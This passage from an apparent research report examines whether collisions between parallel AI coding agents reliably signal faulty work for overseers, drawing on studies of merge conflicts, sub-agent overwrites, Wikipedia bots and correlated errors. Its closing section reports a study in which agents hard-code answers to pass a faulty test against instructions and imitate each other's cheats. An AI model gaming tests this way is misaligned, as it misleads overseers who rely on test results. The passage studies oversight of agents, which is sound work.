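| Cursor | 7,196 | 19.75% |
| GitHub Copilot | 16,954 | 15.24% |

Codex supplied 69% of the sample, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex. The table doesn't show that Codex is worse at avoiding conflicts, because the agents worked in different repositories and made changes of different sizes. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, notes that most repositories in AIDev received pull requests from only one agent, which makes it hard to separate an agent's effect from that of the projects that use it. After adjusting for the agent, the size of the change and several features of the repository, Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about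 18% of the remaining variation in conflicts.

Russo also found that conflict rates were almost the same in repositories that used several brands of agent (30.8%) and those that used one (31.2%). Adding a second brand doesn't seem to cause many extra conflicts with the base branch. But the number of brands is a crude measure of how many agents are working in a repository at once, because one product can run many sessions in parallel.

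### Sub-agents in one workspace

Pull requests keep each agent's work on a separate branch, so git can compare the versions. Coding agents now also divide a task among sub-agents, which are helpers that a main agent starts. The sub-agents may all write to the same folder, with no merge step.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, studied this arrangement in Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code (a coding agent from the Chinese company Moonshot), running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Each agent attempted 354 programming tasks twice, once with sub-agents enabled and once without. The researchers read the logs of all 1,062 runs with sub-agents and compared each with the matching run without them. Two people labeled each run independently, and their agreement was fairly good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

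They found 804 instances of failed coordination in 650 of the runs.

| Type of failure | Instances | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | 267 | 33.2% | A sub-agent overwrites the main agent's file |
| Managing sub-agents | 233 | 29.0% | A sub-agent fails and nobody takes over its work |
| Dividing up the task | 229 | 28.5% | No agent is responsible for a required module |
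| Passing on information | 75 | 9.3% | One sub-agent returns a number where another expects text |

Of the 267 shared-state failures, 120 were overwritten deliverables, meaning the files that the task asked for. Another 54 involved things outside the project's files, such as temporary folders and installed programs.

In one run, Codex was translating part of a software library into Rust. The main agent wrote and compiled `test5.rs` and its supporting modules. A sub-agent later replaced `test5.rs` and the project's build settings with versions that arranged the modules differently. The main agent discovered the change and had to reconcile the two designs. The finished program passed its official test.

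In the second case, Claude Code was rebuilding a command-line tool, and two of its sub-agents had each chosen the folder `/tmp/t1` for their test data. The sub-agent working on Markdown output set up its data first. The one working on JSON output then deleted the folder and put its own data there. The Markdown sub-agent didn't notice and kept testing with the wrong data.

Neither of these collisions would have triggered a git conflict, because the agents were writing straight to shared files. Simultaneous writes were especially common with Codex, where they made up 62.9% of all the failures that Li and colleagues identified. One likely reason is that Codex's sub-agents all work in the same folder as the main agent, as Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) explain in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*

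The other 537 failures (66.8%) did not involve shared state. In one, Kimi Code's main agent divided work among 20 sub-agents and waited for all of them to finish. It assumed they had two hours, but the whole task had a 40-minute limit. Time ran out before it could combine their work, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests. Monitoring for overwritten files would not have detected this failure.

The 33.2% is a share of coordination failures, so it is a poor measure of how often agents collide. Since one run can contain several failures, shared-state problems affected at most 267 of the 1,062 runs, or about a quarter. Some of those runs, including the one with `test5.rs`, still produced a correct program. The mix of failures also depends on the setting, and the time limits on these benchmark tasks probably led to more unfinished work than an ordinary project would have. Each agent attempted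 each task only once in each mode, so some of the differences between agents could be due to chance.

### What a supervisor would have seen

All three studies count collisions that researchers found afterward. Xu and colleagues merged pairs of branches that perhaps nobody had ever tried to combine. A conflict between two open pull requests normally surfaces only after one of them is merged into the main branch, and it may never surface if someone closes either of them first. People found the sub-agent collisions by reading complete logs, which few supervisors have time to do.

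Project discussions suggest that people rarely write about conflicts even when they exist. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) read the discussions of 545 rejected pull requests from the five agents in AIDev. They identified a merge conflict as the main reason for rejection in 4 cases (0.7%) and found no explanation in 376 (69.0%). *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) similarly attributed 1 of 92 rejections to a merge conflict.

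These figures are far below the 27.67% of unmerged pull requests that Ogenrwot and Businge found to have conflicts. Part of the difference arises because Nakashima and colleagues counted only conflicts that would take significant work to resolve, and gave each rejection a single main reason. Some maintainers may also have seen a conflict and closed the pull request without comment. Either way, an overseer who relied on written discussion would miss most of the conflicts.

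A conflict could still be useful when it does appear, because agents' changes often get little review. According to Russo, only 39.7% of the agent pull requests in the better-known repositories drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and some of those accounts were bots. Of the agent pull requests that were merged, 57.7% went in within six minutes. A failed merge may therefore be the only thing that makes a person look at a change. None of the three studies recorded whether anyone did look, or what they found.

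The pull-request data are also old for this field. They end in July 2025, and *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) gives May 16 of that year as the start of collection for Codex. Almost two-thirds of the pull requests that Xu and colleagues studied come from Codex's first eleven weeks in the dataset. Newer models still often fail when their tasks conflict. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 pairs of tasks that required incompatible edits to the same code. One agent given both tasks satisfied both in 62% of cases, but two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, did so in only 16%. That test can't show how often agents collide in practice, because the researchers chose tasks whose separate solutions could not be merged.

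Even a perfect count of collisions would give an overseer the share of all edits that collide (c), but not the separate collision rates for faulty and sound edits that the precision formula needs. Precision still can't exceed p/c, where p is the share of edits that are faulty. If 5% of edits are faulty and 20% of all edits collide, at most a quarter of the colliding edits can be faulty, even if every faulty edit collides.

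## Does a collision mean that something is wrong?

A count of collisions doesn't show how many of them point to faulty work. In the invented example of 1,000 edits, only about 7% of collisions did, because most edits were sound and many of the sound ones collided too. Much of the real evidence comes from software written by people, where researchers can track a conflicting line of code and see whether anyone later had to fix it.

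### Merge conflicts and later bug fixes

For *An empirical investigation into merge conflicts and their effect on software quality* (2019), Brindescu, Ahmed and colleagues repeated 36,122 merges from 143 open-source Java projects. Git reported a conflict in 6,979 of them (19.3%). For each statement involved in a merge, the researchers counted the bug fixes that later changed it, stopping at the first change made for another reason. Code from conflicting merges was more likely to need a fix, with an odds ratio of 2.38.

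Suppose again that 5% of edits are faulty and 20% of the sound ones collide. The odds that a sound edit collides are then 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of about 0.6 for a faulty edit, so about 37% of faulty edits collide. Out of 1,000 edits, about 19 faulty ones and 190 sound ones would collide. Even if the association is real and holds for agents, an overseer who checked only collisions would find a fault in about 9% of them, compared with 5% of edits picked at random. The counts of agents' conflicting pull requests don't include later bug fixes, so we can't tell from them whether the association holds for agents.

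The association may partly reflect the size of the changes, which Brindescu and colleagues didn't adjust for in this comparison. Large changes have more room for bugs and also conflict more often. Ogenrwot and Businge found that agents' large pull requests conflicted about three times as often as their two-line ones.

Suppose agents make 500 small edits and 500 large ones. Of the small edits, 2% are faulty and 10% collide; of the large ones, 8% are faulty and 30% collide. Within each size, faulty and sound edits collide equally often. Then 200 edits would collide, and 13 of them (6.5%) would be faulty, compared with 37 of the other 800 (4.6%). The colliding edits would be faulty more often only because more of them are large, so the overseer would do better to ignore collisions and check the large edits, of which 8% are faulty.

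The measure of bugs is also rough. Brindescu and colleagues trained software to recognize bug fixes from the words in each commit's description. In tests, 63% of the commits it labeled as fixes were fixes, and it found only 43% of the real ones. The category also included improvements such as clean-ups and optimizations. If the software made these mistakes equally often for conflicting and clean merges, the mistakes probably made the difference between the two kinds of merge look smaller than it was.

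In the paper's data, the odds that code later needed a fix were about 27 times as high after a conflict involving the program's logic as after one involving only spacing, comments or other minor matters (odds ratio 26.81). But changing the spacing in a Java program almost never causes a bug, so much of this gap probably reflects only whether the edits changed how the program runs. A comparison among conflicts that all involved logic is more useful. Some of these came from unrelated changes in the same place, as when two developers add different entries to one list. The odds of a later fix were about half as high for these as for conflicts in which the changes affected each other (odds ratio 0.47).

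A later bug fix doesn't show when the bug entered the code. Brindescu and colleagues think some bugs were already in the branches and others came from resolving the conflict. In 60.8% of conflicts, developers altered existing lines or wrote new ones to resolve the conflict, and the researchers suspect that this work gets less review than an ordinary change. If the bug came from the resolution, the overseer should review the merged code but has no reason to suspect either agent's original edit.

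Amaral, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *How (not) to find bugs*, found instead that conflicting merges in 29 Apache projects were no more likely to introduce bugs than regular commits. They used SZZ, an algorithm that starts from a bug fix and traces the affected lines back to the commit that introduced the bug. Amaral's master's thesis on the same question, *What Could the Source Code History Tell Us About Errors* (2020), reported that SZZ traced bugs to only 3.62% of conflicting merges.

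These results don't necessarily contradict Brindescu and colleagues. The thesis checked whether SZZ blamed the merge commit itself. If a faulty line came unchanged from one of the branches, SZZ would normally blame an earlier commit in that branch. The 3.62% therefore probably covers mostly bugs that people added while resolving conflicts, while Brindescu and colleagues counted fixes to the conflicting code wherever the bug came from. Neither figure measures how often one of the colliding edits was already faulty, which is what an overseer would most like to know.

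*ConE* (Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues, 2021) examined six months of overlapping edits in six large Microsoft repositories, whether or not they led to a conflict. It counted an edit as concurrent if two open pull requests were changing the same file. Files with more concurrent edits also tended to appear in more bug fixes. The correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.47 across the repositories, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. For edits that didn't overlap, it ranged from −0.46 to 0.12, so the pattern isn't only due to some files being edited more often. But the bugs could be causing the overlap, since a serious bug may lead several people to edit the same file at once.

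### Collisions that seem harmless

Programmers have long argued about whether a collision inside a single program can be harmless. A program can run several threads, sequences of instructions that run at the same time and share memory. Boehm (2012), in *Nondeterminism is Unavoidable, but Data Races are Pure Evil*, defines a data race as two threads accessing the same memory location, at least one of them to write, with nothing controlling the order. Tools can find more races than programmers have time to investigate, and many of these races don't seem to affect the program's result.

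One way to sort races is to record the program as it runs, then replay the recording twice, once for each order of the two operations. If both replays give the same result, the race is potentially benign. An overseer could run a similar test on two agents' edits. If the agents save 130 and 120 as the connection limit, the final value depends on who saves last, so the test would flag the collision. But if both agents set the limit to 10,000 by mistake, the test would classify the collision as harmless, because it checks only whether the order of the edits changes the result, not whether either edit is right.

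In *How to Miscompile Programs with "Benign" Data Races* (2011), Boehm also disputes that programmers can safely call a race benign. According to a summary in a Mozilla blog post, he argues that a programmer can correctly conclude that a race is benign by studying the machine code a computer runs, but that doing so from C or C++ source code is almost impossible.

The reason is that the compiler may rearrange the program in ways that the programmer doesn't expect. In one of Boehm's examples, one thread stores 42 in `x` and then sets `done` to true. Another thread waits until `done` is true, then reads `x`, which should be 42. The compiler may read `done` only once, in which case the second thread can wait forever. The compiler or the processor may also set `done` before it stores 42, so that the second thread continues with the old value of `x`. The program may pass every test and then fail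 after someone recompiles it or upgrades the operating system.

The argument doesn't fully apply to agents, since no compiler rearranges their edits to a shared file. But a harmless collision between agents can also become harmful when conditions change. If two agents each regenerate a project's lockfile, they will usually write the same list of package versions. If a new version of a package comes out between the two runs, the lists may differ, and the project will get the version in whichever list is saved last.

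### When bots undo each other's edits

Wikipedia keeps a public record of its edits, including those by bots, which are scripts that do repetitive maintenance. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) studied bots in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 by counting reverts, which undo an edit by restoring an earlier version of the article. Earlier researchers had used reverts to find disputes between human editors.

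On English Wikipedia, bots had reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the ten years, compared with 3 times for humans reverting humans. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that bots make many more edits and that a smaller share of their edits are reverts, so the higher count didn't mean bots fought more. But pairs of bots were more likely than pairs of people to revert each other in turn. Reverts were typically about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. The researchers described these as "fights" between programs meant to help, and thought they probably arose because the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the disagreement was between bots that maintained links from one language edition to another.

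Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated the study in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* and concluded that the great majority of these reverts were routine and often cooperative work. They classified the reverts partly by the short summaries that accompany edits, and studied how Wikipedia's editors approve and supervise bots.

Their opening example is Addbot, which reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days in March 2013. This was after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, but their method would have counted it as a huge conflict. Addbot was removing links between language editions because a central database called Wikidata now stored them. Its operator had applied for permission, the group that approves bots had discussed and accepted the plan, and a public page showed where the bot would run. The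 other bots had done nothing wrong either, since their links had been needed until the database replaced them.

Geiger and Halfaker accept that real conflicts between bots happen too, but not on the scale that the earlier study had reported.

Human editors can also cause bots to undo each other's work. Suppose "Big Apple" sends readers to "New York", and an editor renames that page "New York City". A bot updates "Big Apple" to point directly to the new name. If another editor reverses the renaming, a second bot will change "Big Apple" back. This restores an earlier version of "Big Apple", so the method counts a revert, even though both bots did the same job correctly. If editors keep renaming the page, the bots will appear to be in a long fight.

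The log therefore shows that one edit undid another, but not why. Geiger and Halfaker imagine two bots in conflict over removing images from articles. Their owners might disagree about whether to remove images that lack a proper copyright justification, or they might agree on that but differ about what counts as a proper justification. Or one owner might be angry with the other and have written a bot to undo all of that person's edits. These situations call for different responses, but the log would record all of them as reverts.

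Overwritten files are just as ambiguous. Suppose agent A raises the connection limit from 100 to 130, and agent B later changes it back to 100. B may have decided that A was wrong, or someone may have asked B to restore the normal limit after a test. B may also have been working from an old copy and never seen A's change. The file would end up the same in all three cases, so to tell which one happened, an overseer needs to know what each agent was asked to do and which version of the file it had read.

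If Geiger and Halfaker are right, an overseer who treated every revert between bots as a sign of a fight would have been wrong in the great majority of cases. Geiger and Halfaker asked whether the bots were in conflict, and a bot can do routine work incorrectly, so their result isn't a measure of precision as defined earlier. The rate could also be quite different for AI agents, because Wikipedia's bots have narrow tasks that people approve in advance, while an AI agent may get a new task every few minutes and leave no comparable record of what it was supposed to do.

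### One developer's tripwire

*They share a disk* (PHP Boy Scout, 2026) describes a simple alarm for AI agents. Its author, a software developer, runs up to a dozen agent sessions at once on one computer, usually on different projects. After losing an hour to changes of unknown origin, the developer used a script to record the state of every repository. When a clean repository gained uncommitted changes, the script announced the repository's name and branch once.

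In about a week, the alarm went off for five repositories. In each case, a session was doing its assigned work in the right place. The developer couldn't at first explain some deleted, renamed and moved files, then realized that their own attempt to tidy up by hand had caused the changes. The alarm found no case of one agent interfering with another's work.

This is one person's experience with a handful of alarms, so it is weak evidence about the rate elsewhere. Even if 45% of such alarms pointed to a fault, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of five alarms did. The script also detected activity rather than collisions. A second session that started editing a repository with uncommitted changes would not have triggered a new alarm, although that is when two agents are most likely to overwrite each other.

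The developer still found the week useful, having learned whether the sessions were getting in each other's way. An alarm that fires only on legitimate work can reassure someone who has five alerts a week to check. The same person would probably stop reading hundreds of alerts, so the developer limited the script to one announcement per repository.

### What would raise precision?

The table returns to the invented example. Each row changes one of the three inputs and leaves the others alone.

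| Change to the example | Faulty edits that collide | Sound edits that collide | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: 5% of edits are faulty; 30% of faulty and 20% of sound edits collide | 15 | 190 | 7% |
| 60% of faulty edits collide | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| All faulty edits collide | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| 10% of sound edits collide | 15 | 95 | 14% |
| 2% of sound edits collide | 15 | 19 | 44% |
| 10% of edits are faulty | 30 | 180 | 14% |

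Doubling the collision rate for faulty edits raises precision exactly as much as halving the rate for sound ones. But the rate for faulty edits can't go above 100%, which limits precision to 21% in this example. Lowering the rate for sound edits has no such limit, so it leaves the most room for improvement. Precision also rises when agents make more mistakes, but that isn't a desirable way to improve it.

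An overseer could get some of that reduction by discarding collisions that are clearly harmless. Brindescu and colleagues found that about 24% of the conflicts they studied involved only formatting or comments. Subramanian and colleagues found that at least 29% of the conflicts they examined between agents' pull requests came from edits that one branch had inherited from the main branch. If the overseer could remove both kinds at those rates without losing any faulty edits, the 190 false signals would drop to about 103, but precision would still be only about 13%. To reach 44%, the overseer would have to remove nine out of ten false signals and keep every true one.

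Maddila and colleagues built a much stricter filter, called ConE, for Microsoft's human developers. It normally warns a developer only if another open pull request changes at least half of the files in the developer's own. It can also give a warning if the two pull requests share at least two files that people rarely edit at the same time. The idea behind this rule is that a collision is more informative where collisions are unusual.

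The evidence for the rule is weaker than it looks. Rarely overlapping files made up only 2% of all files, but 21.7% of bug fixes changed at least one. However, a bug fix can change many files, and twelve files picked at random would include at least one of these about 22% of the time.

Because of the filters, ConE gave warnings on only 775 of 23,265 pull requests (3.3%). Developers marked 554 of the warnings (71%) as "resolved", meaning they agreed with them, and 74 (10%) as "won't fix". In a random sample of 100 warnings, though, only 45 were "resolved" and 35 were "won't fix". At the overall rate, only about 10 of the 100 would have been "won't fix", so the 71% may be too high.

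Even the warnings developers liked often had nothing to do with faulty code. One developer learned from a warning that a colleague had made more progress on the same problem, so he or she abandoned the duplicate pull request and contributed to the colleague's instead. The warning saved time, but the precision formula would count it as a false alarm if the duplicate code was sound. Most developers who rejected a warning already knew about the other pull request.

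Low precision may be acceptable if collisions are quick to check. With the original inputs, an overseer would have to check about 14 collisions to find one faulty edit, compared with 20 edits picked at random. At two minutes per check, finding a fault would take less than half an hour. It could take days if the overseer has to reconstruct what two agents were trying to do, as Geiger and Halfaker did for bots.

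Strict filters can also remove the collisions that matter. ConE ignores configuration files because developers at Microsoft often edit them at the same time without trouble. The researchers accepted missing some real problems to reduce false alarms. A tool with the same rule would not have warned anyone about the two agents that changed the connection limit.

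## Which errors never produce a collision?

An overseer who checked every collision would still miss the errors that never cause one. An error can avoid a collision because no other agent touches the faulty work, because other agents' changes merge cleanly with it, or because several agents make the same mistake.

### No other agent touches the faulty work

Suppose 10 agents work on a project with 1,000 files, and each edits 20 files at random. Agent A puts a bug in one of its files. Each of the other nine agents has a 2% chance of editing that file too, so the chance that at least one of them does is

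1 − 0.98^9 ≈ 17%

If a collision requires two edits to the same file, collisions can flag at most 17% of A's bugs. The files that A edited correctly have the same 17% chance of a second edit, so a collision isn't evidence of a bug. With 50 agents, the chance of a second edit rises to 63%.

Real agents seem to overlap less than those in the example. Two agents in the example share at least one file about a third of the time, compared with 7.38% of the pull request pairs that Subramanian and colleagues examined. If each agent edits 9 files instead of 20, the example gives roughly that rate, and the chance that another agent edits A's faulty file is about 8%.

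Agents also don't choose files at random. The file names that Subramanian and colleagues most often found in both pull requests include `README.md`, which introduces a project, and `package.json`, which lists the outside software it needs. Suppose each of the 10 agents makes half of its 20 edits in a group of 20 popular files and the other half in the remaining 980. If A's bug is in a popular file, another agent will almost certainly edit that file (99.8%). If the bug is in any other file, the chance is only 9%. Averaged over all edits, the chance of an overlap rises from 17% to 54%, but a bug in a rarely edited file is less likely to cause a collision than it would be if agents chose files at random.

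If the operator assigns each file to only one agent, no two agents will edit the same file. Some agents keep apart even without such a rule. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared repository. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files and often abandoned pull requests that conflicted. Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because they rarely edited each other's files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their work.

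An overseer who counted conflicts would have thought Opus 4.8 was doing much better than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 was better at getting work merged, but the games were bad with every model: they didn't run at human speed, and their interfaces were hard to understand.

Software can also keep agents' work from overlapping. Subramanian and colleagues replayed the histories of 97 repositories and delayed pull requests that a trained model predicted would overlap with work in progress. In the median repository, this removed 91.7% of the overlaps, though the work took 65% longer. Delaying pull requests does nothing about mistakes that agents make in their own files.

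Li and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind. Four of Kimi Code's sub-agents wrote separate modules while converting the software library bidict. The main agent knew that the new version simplified some error messages and handled some arguments differently. It then tested only the normal output and exit codes, not the separate channel where programs print errors. The sub-agents had no reason to collide, and the only agent that knew about the differences didn't follow up on them.

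### The changes meet but merge cleanly

In Subramanian and colleagues' data, only 5.0% of pairs with one shared source file had a textual conflict. At that rate, fewer than 1% of the faulty files in the first example would cause a conflict (17% × 5%). An overseer depends on a compiler or a test to detect the rest.

In *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts* (2011), Brun, Holmes and colleagues measured how often that happens in software written by people. They repeated the merges of three open-source projects whose tests they could run, then built and tested the merged code.

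| Project | Merges with no textual conflict | Failed to build | Failed tests | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,135 | 2 | 53 | 5% |
| Perl5 | 171 | 7 | 51 | 34% |
| Voldemort | 122 | 15 | 5 | 16% |
| Total | 1,428 | 24 | 109 | 9% |

The paper's text gives a 33% failure rate for clean merges, which doesn't match its table. The 33% is the share of build and test failures among all 399 conflicts, and the other 266 were textual. Git alone would therefore have reported about two-thirds of the conflicts that git, the build and the tests found together. Both figures leave out conflicts that no test covered.

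The 9% may still be too high as an estimate of how often two sets of changes conflict. Brun and colleagues counted a merge as a failure if the merged code failed, and some of that code may have been broken before the merge.

The longer journal version, *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun et al., 2013), found that in 20% of cases where two versions could have merged cleanly, a textual conflict developed later as the developers kept working. Frequent merging avoids those conflicts. Many agent pull requests are merged within minutes, so textual conflicts may have little time to develop, regardless of the work's quality.

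There is no comparable failure rate for agents' clean merges on GitHub, because Xu and colleagues tested only for textual conflicts. Xia, Wu and Park studied the problem experimentally in *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026). In their opening example, one agent makes an online service faster by saving a copy of each price after the first lookup, and changes the existing update function to delete the old copy. A second agent, working separately, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges the two without a conflict. But if someone then uses the new function to cut a price from 100 to 80, the service may still show 100.

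To isolate such faults, Xia and colleagues ran the same tests on each change alone and on the two together. If F_A, F_B and F_AB are the sets of tests that fail in those three cases, the failures that come from combining the changes are

F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)

that is, the tests that fail on the merged code but on neither change alone. The precaution made a big difference. At first the researchers had tested each change alone only against its own task's tests, and the merged code against both sets. If one agent's change broke the other task by itself, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like a conflict.

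Using the corrected method, the researchers gave agents 417 pairs of tasks taken from real pull requests to Django, a framework for building websites. Both pull requests in a pair changed at least one source file in common. Only 1 of 834 runs had a failure caused by combining the changes. The researchers also designed tasks around 12 real Django functions, in which a script changed how a function had to be called while an agent wrote code that called it the old way. Combining the changes caused a failure in 105 of 108 of these runs.

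These results differ so much because of how the researchers chose the tasks. The real pull requests had already been through development and review, which had probably made them compatible, while the designed tasks were meant to conflict. The rate for unreviewed agent work could be anywhere in between, and Xia and colleagues say measuring it would require records of parallel work from before review.

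Agents that talk to each other can avoid textual conflicts and still produce incompatible work. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two features to add to the same code. The agents worked on separate copies and could send each other messages. Pairs that exchanged a plan in the first turn conflicted in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for pairs that didn't.

But sending messages didn't make the pairs more successful. After software resolved simple merge conflicts, GPT-5 agents completed 27.9% of the tasks with or without messages. The researchers explain this by distinguishing between agreeing on where to edit and agreeing on what to build. In one failed run, the agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, if messages remove textual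 conflicts but not incompatible designs, the overseer gets fewer warnings about the same number of failures.

*The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) measured how well a program could detect incompatible designs. Two agents running Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote some of the functions in a small program. One was told to store data as lists and the other as dictionaries, which look up items by name. Neither could see the code that set up the shared data. Software then combined their functions, so a textual conflict was impossible.

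When the agents had a full description of the task, the combined programs passed 58% of their tests, compared with 89% for a single agent that could see the setup code. When they had only the names and inputs of the functions, the pass rates were 25% and 56%. A detector that compared how the two agents' code used the shared data flagged 63% of the failed programs, and 75% of the programs it flagged had failed.

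Sensitivity would probably be lower than this in ordinary work. Chacón Sartori chose lists and dictionaries partly because a mismatch between them is easy to detect. If two agents disagree about whether a price includes tax, both may store it as a number, and a detector that compares data types would miss the disagreement.

Testing the combined code would catch some of these faults, if someone has written a test for them. *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026), a developer's blog post, recommends running such tests and deciding which agent is responsible for each interface, not just each file. Assigning files prevents textual conflicts but not all build and semantic conflicts, because two agents with separate files can still depend on the same interface.

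### The agents make the same mistake

Suppose agents A and B both choose a value for the same timeout, each gets it wrong 10% of the time, and there is only one wrong value they might choose. If their mistakes are unrelated, B will choose a different value in 90% of the cases where A is wrong. If B repeats A's mistake 60% of the time, their values will differ in only 40% of those cases. Git merges identical edits without a warning, so the other 60% would go through as if the agents had confirmed each other's work.

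Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. In N-version programming, several people separately write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

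Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran it on a million more. The programs were very reliable. Of the 27, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six never failed.

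Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed. Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests, so the students having the same teachers doesn't explain those failures.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. One condition in the specification depended on whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be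 harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They didn't think the specification caused the shared faults they examined.

A comparison could catch some of the 1,255 shared failures, because each program produced 241 results per test and two programs could both fail with different wrong results. The experiment still shows that we can't assume separate authors make unrelated mistakes, even when they don't copy each other.

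Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper, and people have started to experiment with the method again, according to a blog post, *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But language models share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They gave the same wrong answer more often if they were individually accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. Xu and colleagues found that overlapping agent pull requests nearly always come from the same product. Many of the agents behind them therefore probably run the same or closely related models.

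Using different developers' models may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Part of the correlation may come from questions that nobody could have answered with confidence. If two forecasters say 50% for every yes-or-no question, their errors are perfectly correlated, even though neither has made a specific mistake. These are also older models, and forecasting is a different task from editing files. The result is reason to doubt that a second company's agent will contradict the first one's errors, but it doesn't show how often the two would write the same bug.

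### Similar agents collide over names and resources

Similar agents can still collide often. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them chose the name `mvp-game-loop` for a new branch. In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

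Agents collide over a name when they choose the same one, and conflict over a setting when they choose different values. Making agents more alike therefore leads to more collisions over names and fewer over mistakes. None of the 18 agents was necessarily wrong to call its branch `mvp-game-loop`. If all 18 had misunderstood the game in the same way, their code might have merged without any sign of the mistake.

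This could make checking collisions a worse way to find errors than checking edits at random. In the earlier example with 1,000 edits, 30% of the 50 faulty edits and 20% of the 950 sound ones collided. If greater similarity swapped those rates, 10 faulty edits and 285 sound ones would collide. Precision would then be about 3%, compared with 5% for edits picked at random.

Agents that all make the same bad decision can still collide if that decision uses up something scarce. Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, with no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117.

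An overseer would almost certainly have noticed that many rejected requests, and they did point to a real problem. But they all had nearly the same cause, so the overseer would have needed to group them for the count to be useful. The agents could also have shared a mistake that used no extra capacity, such as submitting every job with the wrong settings, and the rejections wouldn't have revealed it.

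The examples come from experiments with little variety among the agents, so they show what can happen rather than how often it does. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different tasks, histories and underlying models, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Cheating that spreads without a conflict

Agents can also pick up bad behavior by reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code for specific test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the expected wrong answer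 for that one input.

Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, each agent worked in a private copy of the task but could read a record of its teammates' earlier submissions. Software labeled each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

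The agents never edited each other's files, so a version check or merge tool had nothing to detect. Looking for disagreement could even have misled an overseer. If 15 agents in a team of 16 cheat, their programs all pass the tests and only the honest agent's program fails, so the honest agent is the one that stands out.

Catching a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents could still see the rejected code in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it also cheated. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem in the same conversation, even when the new record was empty. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

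Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Some of the cheating may have had another cause, since in a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test made 14% of agents cheat.

The effect depends on the model. One accepted cheat in the record raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the rates could be very different in ordinary work.

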